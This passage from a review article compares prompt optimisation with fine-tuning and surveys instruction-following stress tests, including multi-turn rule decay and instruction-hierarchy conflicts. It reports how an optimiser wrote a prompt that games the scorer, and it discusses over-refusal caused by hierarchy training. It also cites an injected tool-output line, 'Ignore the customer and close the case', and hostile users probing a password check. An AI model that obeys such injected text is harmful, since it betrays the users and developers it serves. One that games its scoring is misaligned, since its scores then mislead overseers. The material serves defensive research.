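| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against articles) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
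| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

In the ICLR 2026 version, Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's full rollout budgets were still 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's.

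GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes almost entirely from the two tasks that involve searching for articles. On the other four, its lead averages less than one point, and GRPO clearly won on one of them, AIME. GRPO trained low-rank adapters, but full fine-tuning gave a similar result, so the adapters don't explain GRPO's lower average score.

A prompt written for one model can also be used on another. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0% to 62.0% without being changed, compared with 65.2% when GEPA wrote prompts for GPT-4.1 mini itself. Low-rank adapters can't be transferred this way because they only fit the weights they were trained with.

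Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a much simpler search than GEPA's, in which a model writes prompts after seeing a few random examples and a program keeps the prompt that scores best. On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, this matched GEPA's average of about 61% with 55% fewer rollouts, though GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA. These figures come from single runs, so small differences are unreliable, but they suggest that much of GEPA's gain comes from trying many prompts and keeping the best, rather than from its criticism.

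### What longer training changes

In May 2026, Tiwari and colleagues, including GEPA's first author, wrote that changing the prompt "cannot by itself typically match" the gains from changing the weights. They tested this on three tasks. In CodeIO, the model predicts what a Python function returns. In HoVer-hard, it writes a search query to find the articles needed to check a claim. In Polaris, it solves difficult mathematics problems.

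On CodeIO, GEPA alone raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4%. On HoVer-hard, GEPA raised it from 2.6% to 10.1%, and reinforcement learning reached 19.7%. Reinforcement learning's lead reverses the earlier result, even though HoVer-hard and the earlier HoVer task draw their claims from the same source.

The amount of training is a likely reason. By the time of the CodeIO comparison, reinforcement learning had run for 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts each. The total, about 280,000 rollouts, is nearly twelve times what GRPO received in the GEPA experiments. The tasks and the training recipe also differed, so the amount of training may not be the whole explanation.

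Prompts showed an early advantage on a synthetic puzzle about finding paths in a graph. Reinforcement learning alone scored close to zero for about 250 steps, because the model found almost no valid paths to learn from. When Tiwari and colleagues added prompt optimisation, the score started to rise around step 50. Prompt optimisation could use written feedback on where a path had failed, and the improved prompts produced the first successes for training to reinforce.

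### Training the prompt and the weights together

Tiwari and colleagues call this combination Fast-Slow Training. Every six training steps, GEPA revises the prompts using the model's current weights and returns four or eight prompts. The model then answers each training problem under each of these prompts, and reinforcement learning compares the answers as one group. The weight updates therefore reflect differences between prompts as well as chance differences between answers.

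To estimate where each method would level off, the researchers fitted a curve to accuracy over the course of training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C the amount of training, C_mid the midpoint of the rise and B its steepness. The fitted ceilings were higher for joint training than for reinforcement learning alone, at 47.4% versus 43.0% on CodeIO, 49.2% versus 46.4% on the mathematics problems, and 25.0% versus 17.3% on HoVer-hard.

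The last pair overstates the difference. Reinforcement learning actually reached 19.7% on HoVer-hard at its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which is above its supposed ceiling. The measured scores show smaller but fairly consistent leads:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Optimised prompt only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
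| Optimised prompt, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Joint training | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Optimising the prompt first and then training the weights with that prompt fixed gave no lasting benefit. On HoVer-hard, this was true even when the first stage got as many prompt trials as joint training. Presumably the weights eventually learn whatever the fixed prompt supplied.

Optimising the prompt after training helped more. In a separate evaluation on 221 HoVer-hard problems, it raised accuracy from 16.4% to 19.3%, compared with 21.2% for joint training. A gap of two points on 221 problems could partly be chance, but joint training also scored higher on CodeIO, with 43.1% against 39.3% for a prompt optimised afterwards.

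Joint training makes the model depend on its prompt. On CodeIO, the jointly trained weights scored 43.1% with the prompt they were trained with and 25.1% without it, while weights from ordinary reinforcement learning scored 38.1% without any optimised prompt. On HoVer-hard, giving the jointly trained weights a prompt optimised for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%. A developer who trains this way has to deploy the weights and prompt together, and can no longer rewrite the prompt as freely.

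On CodeIO and HoVer-hard, the method reached reinforcement learning's best score in a third of the steps, and with about half the rollouts once the prompt trials are included. But each step on CodeIO took twice as long, so the saving in time was smaller.

### Drift, forgetting and the next task

Training for one task can damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also make the model worse at learning later tasks, which they call loss of plasticity. A common way to measure how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

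KL(π_trained ‖ π_base) = Σ π_trained(y) · ln(π_trained(y) / π_base(y))

The divergence is zero if both models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the original model gives "fault" and "refund" probabilities of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

At the same accuracy, joint training produced up to 70% less divergence from the original model than reinforcement learning alone. The prompt contains some of the task's details, so fewer of them have to be trained into the weights. On mathematics problems, however, there was practically no difference. Tiwari and colleagues used a different starting model for those problems, which followed instructions less well, and nearly all of the improvement came from the weights.

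Less drift didn't translate into better scores on other tasks. When the researchers tested both kinds of model on related benchmarks without an optimised prompt, they did about equally well. The evidence for better learning of new tasks is stronger. The researchers first trained models on mathematics or physics, then gave each one 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on HoVer-hard:

- After reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy on HoVer-hard fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. After joint training on mathematics, the model learned HoVer-hard nearly as well as an untouched one.
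- After physics, the gap was much smaller, with 19.9% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 24.2% for the jointly trained one.

The physics result shows that the collapse after mathematics isn't inevitable. A third experiment changed the task every 200 steps during one run. In the second stage, on CodeIO, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by 2.6 points and joint training by 21.3. Joint training could also keep revising its prompts during this stage, so its larger gain doesn't come from better-preserved weights alone.

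### When the search for a prompt fails

Prompt optimisation needs prompts whose scores differ by more than chance. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write system prompts for another whose weights stayed fixed. This raised scores on IFBench but not on AIME, and GEPA showed the same pattern in their tests.

They explain the difference by splitting the variation in the prompts' measured scores into two parts. If p is a prompt's true success rate on a question and M is the number of answers sampled, then approximately

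variance of measured scores = average of p(1 − p) / M + variance of p

The variance in prompts' measured scores comes partly from sampling noise and partly from real differences between the prompts. Suppose eight of 16 prompts have a true success rate of 50% on every question and the other eight have 54%. The real variance is 0.0004. With 30 questions and two answers to each, the noise variance is about 0.004, ten times as large, so a program that chooses prompts by score will often pick a worse one. On IFBench the real differences between prompts were larger than the noise, and on AIME they were smaller.

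Adding more questions reduces noise, but it can shrink the real differences between prompts. If one prompt scores 80% on the first question and 20% on the second, and another does the reverse, their averages are identical. Gao and colleagues found that this happens on AIME, where different problems favour different prompts. When they kept only two AIME problems on which the prompts differed clearly, the search produced a prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests. The shop's emails are probably more like IFBench, because a clearer definition of "fault" would help with many of them.

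Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied which kinds of prompt edits help. They collected about 20,000 comparisons between successive prompts from three optimisers, and a model rated each prompt on features such as clarity. Only two of the 60 combinations of feature and task type remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both for tasks with a sequence of steps, such as joining the last letters of words. On these tasks, adding redundant or irrelevant material was associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and adding instructions to monitor one's own reasoning was associated with a gain of 6.2. Optimisers usually change several things at once and choose edits in response to earlier failures, so we can't conclude from these associations that either kind of edit caused the change.

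Better prompts may do little for strong models. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and found no significant gain over the original prompts. They conclude that a prompt can repair errors of format or procedure but can't supply missing knowledge. On 190 graduate-level science questions, for example, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting a revision. GEPA also couldn't make up for a limit of 150 tokens per answer.

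GEPA improved GPT-6's score on a financial analysis task. Yang and Li report a gain of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the two scores they give, 0.704 and 0.891, differ by 0.187. They attribute about a quarter of the gain to the optimiser inferring the scoring rules from its feedback, and the prompt it wrote even included a warning that violations score zero. A prompt like this can raise the score without improving the analysis. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, but a person can read a prompt and delete the line.

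A failed search can also make the prompt worse. In three runs with another optimiser on the financial task, qwen3.8-flash's score fell from 0.67 with the original prompt to between 0.13 and 0.15. Testing the original and optimised prompts on the same new cases would catch this before deployment.

### Making an answer express a concept

Some goals are about the content of an answer and have no correct solution. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It used 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

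For prompting, another model wrote an instruction for each concept. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained on 72 example answers per concept. They also tested internal steering, which alters the vectors the model computes while it runs, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. The simplest version averages those vectors over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and adds the difference to the model's vectors as it writes. Another version adds a vector taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break the model's internal vectors into recognisable features.

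A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the request gets zero. The table averages the two settings that Wu and colleagues tested for each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
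| Fine-tuning of internal vectors (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.68 | – |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting and the best kind of fine-tuning tied on the small model, and prompting was far ahead on the larger one. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts and the small model because of its cost. The steering methods did poorly even though the researchers chose the best strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoders can come close to the low-rank adapter if labelled data guide the choice of features, which would still leave them well behind prompting.

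The task suits prompts particularly well because a model already knows what the Golden Gate Bridge is, and one sentence is enough to ask the model to mention it. Seventy-two examples is also a small training set. The result is weaker evidence about goals that are hard to describe, or about whether the model would keep mentioning the bridge if a user asked it to stop.

### Training a prompt into the weights

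Context distillation starts from a prompt that works and trains the model to behave the same way without it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the basic setup, in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the prompt. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) notes that early versions trained a constitution (Askell and colleagues, 2021) or a persona (Choi and colleagues, 2022) into the model.

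In the older method, the student learns from answers that the teacher wrote. It therefore gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answers instead. For the shop, a training step would go like this:

1. The student reads an email without the five rules and writes a record.
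2. The teacher reads the rules, the email and the student's record, and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In the notation used earlier, with φ for the prompt, training minimises the average over emails x of

KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_teacher(y | φ, x))

which Ye and colleagues compute token by token. The method needs no correct answers, only inputs and a prompt. They tested it with optimised system prompts for medical questions and for recognising harmful content. The table gives accuracy on the medical questions.

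| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The students did better than the model with the prompt, which is surprising for a method based on imitation. Ye and colleagues found the same in experiments on mathematics and games, and suggest that the student benefits from practice on the training questions. They selected the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which somewhat inflates their result.

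Distillation can still do worse than training directly for the score. When Tiwari and colleagues distilled an optimised prompt for HoVer, the student scored higher than prompting alone but levelled off well below joint training.

The trained model no longer has to process the prompt with every request, which saves time and money. Users also can't extract the instructions from the prompt, because they are no longer in it. The main loss is flexibility. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that every new context needs its own training run, which is too slow for interactive use. It proposes a network that learns to do the conversion for new contexts, and *Doc-to-LoRA* similarly produces an adapter directly from a text.

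Distillation can also weaken a model's other abilities, though the losses in these tests were small. Distilling the safety prompt into Qwen2.5-3B with the new method barely changed the model's accuracy on medical questions, while the older method lowered it by about 4 points.

Giving a model the original prompt again after distilling it into the weights can lower accuracy. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell in eight of them, and the prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. This can happen because the training objective controls only π_θ(y | x), the behaviour without the prompt, so nothing stops π_θ(y | φ, x), the behaviour with it, from getting worse during training. Adding a penalty for differences between the two reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned in 12 of the 14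 combinations, and by 7.2 points on average across all 14. Without such a penalty, an employee at the shop who pasted the five rules back in as a reminder could make the records worse.

### Model size, data and number of uses

A larger model can make better use of a prompt, as AxBench shows, but a small model may need training to benefit from the same text. Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write general lessons from solving mathematics problems. Putting these notes into the prompts of models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights could lower their accuracy, while distilling the notes into these models from the larger one raised it. A model as strong as qwen3.8-flash may already do everything that a better prompt would specify. Prompt optimisation therefore seems most useful for models that follow instructions well but still make errors that an instruction can correct.

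With very little data, even searching for a better prompt may not be worthwhile. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) found that with 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every optimiser that revised prompts through criticism. With thousands of varied cases and an automatic score, there is more to gain from reinforcement learning, because the weights can learn different responses to different inputs, while a single prompt has to suit them all.

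The number of uses decides whether training pays for itself. If training costs T dollars and removes L tokens from every request, at a price of c dollars per token, it breaks even after

T / (L · c)

requests, provided that the trained model costs no more to run. Suppose that distillation costs $100 and removes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, at $0.50 per million tokens. The break-even point is 200,000 requests. A shop with 200 emails a day would need almost three years to reach it, and each change to the rules would start the count again. A service with a million requests a day would reach it in about five hours. Caching makes a fixed prompt cheaper to reuse, which moves the break-even point further away for both.

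## Stress tests: rewording, long conversations and conflicting instructions

Most of the experiments so far used one fixed prompt, one request and a user who wanted the same thing as the developer. In practice, developers reword their prompts, conversations run for dozens of turns, and users ask for things the system prompt forbids. Stress tests change one of these conditions and measure how much compliance falls. They can show that a rule is fragile, but not how often it will fail in normal use, because the researchers decide how hard to make the tests.

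### Ten versions of one request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval. A model passed a task only if it succeeded on the original and all nine variants. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, and its variants are of three kinds:

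- A rephrased prompt asks for the same post in other words.
- An extended prompt adds a compatible instruction, such as leaving a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original rule.
- An altered prompt changes the requirement slightly, for example to around 450 words.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but 78.4% of the tasks under the strict rule, the smallest relative loss among 46 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%.

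These losses overstate the effect of wording, since ten prompts give a model ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 had passed each one independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten in 66% of tasks (0.959¹⁰). Its actual score was higher because its failures clustered on the same tasks. Also, only three of the nine variants are pure rewordings. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased prompts in 90.4% of tasks, so rewording alone lowered its score by 5.5 points. The figure was 86.5% with the extended prompts and 88.7% with the altered ones.

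Still, the models always chose the most likely token, so the failures came from the changes in the prompt, not from random sampling. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, just changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many answers fail.

The ordinary score also didn't reliably predict the strict one. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on the full set. Developers can't rely on a model's stated confidence either. When Dong and colleagues asked two models how confident they were of following a prompt, the answers predicted success hardly better than chance. A simple classifier that used the models' internal vectors did better, with an AUC of about 0.76 (0.5 is guessing), but that is still too low to rely on.

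### When fine-tuning makes wording matter less

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models before and after training. The task was to rank passages by whether they answer a search query. With M(θ, φ_k) for the ranking score under the k-th wording of the instruction, sensitivity is

S(θ) = standard deviation of M(θ, φ₁), …, M(θ, φ₁₀)

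The ranking score runs from 0 to 1. Before training, the smallest model scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on which of ten equivalent instructions it received. Choi then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples that all used the same instruction, and tested it with the ten wordings, none of which had appeared in training. One version was trained with a short instruction and the other with a long one that defined relevance in detail.

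| Model | S before training | Short training instruction | Long training instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest, neither trained version's change was distinguishable from zero, but the two versions did differ from each other (by 0.010, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.017). A third instruction, also longer than the short one, gave nearly the same difference. The difference was in the same direction in Gemma-2-9B, though not reliable, and was not in that direction in Mistral-7B.

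The long training instruction may have made the 8B model depend on the definition in that instruction. On the shortest test wording, a simple question about whether the passage answers the query, the model's score fell from 0.702 to 0.690 after training, while its average over all ten wordings rose from 0.710 to 0.729. But the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the training instructions differed in more than length.

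Effects this small can also depend on how the researcher extracts the model's answer. On a second task, about product searches, the 8B model seemed to become more sensitive after training when it wrote its answer freely, but the increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels instead. Badly formatted answers can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the free answers were valid labels.

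General instruction tuning can have the opposite effect. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied what the training rewards. Their loss is

−(λ_p · Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λ_r · Σ log P(answer tokens)) / (number of tokens with a nonzero weight)

Ordinary instruction tuning sets λ_p to 0 and λ_r to 1, so the model learns only from the answers. The researchers tried 35 combinations of λ_p and λ_r on five base models and three datasets, and measured how much misspellings, rewordings and format changes affected the results. The ordinary setting produced the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. It often made a model more sensitive than it had been before tuning, as with Llama-3-8B on all three datasets.

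Lowering λ_r, the weight on the answers, consistently reduced sensitivity. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight on the answers makes a model more likely to memorise typical answer patterns. They also found that ordinary tuning lowered the probability the model assigned to the prompts, which might weaken its understanding of instructions. The best weights differed between models and datasets, so the study gives a range to search rather than a single setting. The reported average gain of 6.55% on general benchmarks is probably too high, because the study compares the best of many settings with one fixed setting on the same tests.

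The two studies don't contradict each other. Choi started from models that already followed instructions and trained them for one narrow job, while Chatterjee and colleagues started from base models and trained them on broad collections. Fine-tuning a small model on the shop's emails would probably make the wording of its instruction matter less for those emails, but might not for other work.

The choice of training data also matters. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a general dataset, its strict score fell slightly. Fine-tuning it instead on variants of IFEval prompts raised the score steadily, to above 45%. Those variants came from the same tasks as the test, with only exact duplicates removed, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

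The most effective remedy in that study needed no training. A program chose among several attempts, as in Vasileva's test. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B beat the best open model's single-attempt score of 71.0%, and the gains levelled off at around twelve attempts.

### Rules that have to last fifty turns

As a chat gets longer, the model moves further from the rules it received at the start. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how long models keep following such rules. They took 1,446 rules from real conversations, such as avoiding pronouns or answering snarkily, and built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. A turn succeeded only if the answer obeyed every rule in force at that point. The table shows how much the success rate fell between the first and last turns, averaged over eleven models.

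| How the user gave the rules | Average fall |
|---|---|
| One rule in the first turn | 26% |
| Three rules in the first turn | 38% |
| Three rules, added one at a time | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

In the study's summary, the drops are more than 11% with one rule and more than 38% with several. The 11% figure seems to describe the better models, since the average drop is more than twice as large. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, lost up to 12% with a single rule, 25% with three at once and 40% with three added in stages.

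When a conversation outgrew a model's context length, the test dropped the oldest turns, which could include the rule. This may explain part of the decline, but not the last row of the table, where every active rule had been given within the previous 15 turns.

Replacing the rule with a new one brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a new rule. The recovery was temporary, and accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start. Rules seem to lose influence as they age, which would fit the theoretical result that additional text dilutes attention, although the test didn't measure attention.

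A judge model graded the answers. In a check against answers of known quality, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of those that obeyed their rule and wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of those that broke it. The success rates are therefore probably too low, but the downward trend is more trustworthy because the same judge graded every turn. The rules in this test came from the user, while the shop's rules would be in the system prompt. The test doesn't show whether they would last longer there.

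### Mistakes that persist

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) continued each conversation until the model had failed three turns in a row. The simulated user added, changed and withdrew rules, switched topics and sometimes returned to an old one. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and followed every rule in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3 Pro followed every rule in 11.4 turns and Llama 4 Maverick in 3.9.

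After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time, compared with 73% of turns overall. The test's design partly explains the low figure. GPT-5 failed about five times per conversation, and the last three failures had to be consecutive, so its recovery rate could hardly have been much above 50%. Some failures presumably also persisted because the same difficult rule still applied.

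Recovery may also be poor because a faulty answer stays in the conversation and acts as an example for the next one. Camassa and Shiller found that earlier replies can override an instruction, though neither study tested whether this explains the poor recovery. If it does, a support system could remove or correct a faulty answer before continuing.

The researchers also ran 50 of the conversations with and without a system prompt that explained the task. Without the prompt, the average share of fully correct turns fell from 61.5% to 52.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 46.3% to 43.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but rose from 35.7% to 37.5% for Llama 4. With so few conversations, only the change for Gemini is large enough to be meaningful. A system prompt can thus help a strong model keep track of a long conversation, but none of the three models was dependable even with one.

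Frequent updates cause a related problem. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model read a stream of changing values and had to give the latest value for each item. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. A customer who keeps revising an order creates a small version of this task, so it is safer to have ordinary software store the current state and put only that in the prompt.

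### Repeating the rules or training for persistence

Developers can often avoid much of the decay by restating the rules. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test that Kutomanov summarises, requirements accumulated over as many as 20 turns of questions about images, and average compliance fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points, which suggests that the models could follow most of the rules but had trouble finding them. Software can add this reminder to every message automatically.

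Training has also helped, though the reported gain is smaller. AdvancedIF contains 1,645 conversations written by experts, some with requirements that carry over many turns and some with rules in a system prompt. Each has a list of up to 20 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. According to Kutomanov, GPT-5 passed 77.9%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded meeting the whole list improved Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points. That gain can't be compared directly with the 22.3 points from repetition, because the tests, models and scoring rules all differ. The two methods can also be combined by giving reminders to a trained model.

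### Who wins in a conflict

Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle arrived in the wrong colour. Mark this as urgent." Under the system prompt, only a danger to somebody's safety is urgent. The instruction hierarchy gives the system prompt priority over the customer's request, so the record should contain `"urgent": false`. The model should still file the complaint as usual. If the model then looked up the order and the delivery company's page contained the line "Ignore the customer and close the case", that line would rank below the customer's email.

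Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models put the system prompt's rules above the user's, using pairs of rules that no answer can satisfy together. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. They tested each pair with either rule in the system prompt, so that a model couldn't succeed just by favoring one of them. Given a single rule, the six models followed it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of answers on average.

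Many of the remaining answers followed the user's rule instead, but some followed neither. For example, an answer in French with an English translation counted as a failure of both language rules. Greater general ability didn't reliably help, since GPT-4o followed the system prompt 40.8% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o mini 45.8%.

The models' default tendencies often affected the output more than the source of a rule did. When both conflicting rules were in the user's message and neither was given priority, every model tended to write in lower case rather than capitals and to leave a keyword out rather than include it. A system prompt that asks for what the model tends to do anyway can therefore seem to have more authority than it has. Only 0.1% to 20.3% of answers, depending on the model, mentioned the conflict, so a developer reading the output would usually see no sign that the model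 had not followed one of the rules.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more levels of the hierarchy, ranking system messages first, then user messages, earlier conversation and tool output. In one of its nine tasks, the model must extract verbs from a text even though the user's message asks for a Spanish translation. The table gives average scores for the main task in three conditions: all instructions in one message, instructions split between levels without conflict, and instructions in conflict.

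| Model | One message | Divided, no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The first column shows that the models could do the tasks, so inability doesn't explain the results in the last column. Llama 3.1 also lost 13.5 points when its instructions came from different levels but agreed.

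In two of the tasks, hostile users tried to get past a password check. GPT-4o scored 91.2 and 96.7 on these, and Llama 3.1 scored 24.4 and 25.2. GPT-4o did worse on the two tasks with conflicting instructions in tool output, scoring 63.8 and 62.5.

Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o's lead probably reflects training on the hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had described in 2024. Geng and colleagues saw a sign of the same training in the answers where GPT-4o acknowledged a conflict. Those answers almost never followed the user's rule, though about half followed neither rule. These results are only indirect evidence that the training worked, because the models differ in many other ways.

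### Stating the priority in the prompt

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model which instructions take priority. Zhang and colleagues tried this in the prompt and found no noticeable improvement. Geng and colleagues used more specific wording and got more varied results. The table shows how often models obeyed only the system prompt's rule under three conditions: no guidance, a sentence in the system prompt saying which rule takes priority, and that sentence plus the labels "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" on the two rules.

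| Model | No guidance | Priority stated | Priority stated, rules labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 36.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 44.3% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 33.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 16.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 37.2% |

The labels helped every model, which suggests that the stronger ones could apply a priority when told exactly which sentences it covered. Without labels, these models did not reliably treat a sentence's place in the system prompt as giving it authority.

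A developer can rarely use this method. The shop can't label a customer's demand because it doesn't know in advance what the demand will be. Geng and colleagues say explicit labels are often impractical in real applications and suggest exploring markers that directly indicate each token's priority to the model. The software that assembles the input could add these markers, since it can distinguish the developer's text from the user's.

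A simpler option for demands the shop expects is to address them in the rule. Its urgency rule already says "whatever the customer asks for", which settles the most likely conflict. The shop can also isolate the judgement, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with subquestions. One call could describe the fault without the customer's demands, and a second could judge the danger from that description, provided it mentions the sparks.

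### Training on conflicts

Geng and colleagues also fine-tuned a low-rank adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on four types of conflict and tested it on the other two, rotating which types were held out. The gains were uneven, even though the training and test tasks were otherwise the same. They call the experiment minimal and say that more extensive training might do better.

OpenAI's *IH-Challenge*, released in March 2026, is a more serious attempt that uses reinforcement learning. In each training task, a higher-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranking message tries to make the model break it. A short program checks whether the answer follows the higher-ranking rule, which avoids relying on a judge model that could misread the conflict. The rules are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means that the model followed the wrong message, not that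 the task was too hard.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks. Its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The tests included kinds of conflict that were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than the rules it practised. This is much stronger evidence for training than the adapter experiment. The starting score also suggests that newer models handle conflicts considerably better than most of those tested in early 2025, although the tests were different.

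The remaining failures matter because a persistent user only has to succeed once, so a rule that must never fail needs a safeguard outside the model. For example, the shop's software could block any refund that an employee hasn't approved, whatever the record contains.

Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. A model that refused everything a user asked would break few of the developer's rules, so it could score well on a test that measures only resistance. OpenAI varied the training tasks partly so that refusing everything would not earn a high reward on all of them. In the shop's case, an overly strict model might treat "please call me before delivery" as an attempt to take control and leave it out of the summary. A test set for the urgency rule should therefore contain ordinary requests as well as improper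 demands.

The right response to conflicting instructions isn't always clear. Zhang and colleagues let a model briefly explain why it was following the higher-ranking instruction, but marked it down for asking which instruction to follow, because that treats the two as equals. In a support chat, a clarifying question may be more useful than silently following the system prompt, especially if the prompt is out of date. A model trained on a score that penalizes such questions could learn not to ask them.

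## Observations of deployed systems and of practice

Collections of real prompts, interviews with developers and companies' accounts of their own failures show how people use models outside the laboratory. This evidence has no control group, since a team that reports success with prompting has rarely also built the same product by training a model. Reports of failures are also selective, because each company decides how much to publish about the faults it investigates, and nobody counts those it fixes without disclosing them.

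### Prompts that developers put in code

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 different prompts from public code on GitHub. Programs reuse these prompts with new inputs. The researchers then used a language model to divide each prompt into separate instructions and label the techniques in it.

The average prompt has 6.85 instruction blocks, and 2.28 of these are constraints, such as a required format or a ban. About 27% of the prompts have no constraints and nearly 14% have five or more, with a maximum of 155. Most real prompts therefore have far fewer constraints than the ten or twenty rules used in the experiments. But even with three rules in a prompt, twelve of Vasileva's fifteen models broke at least one in most answers.

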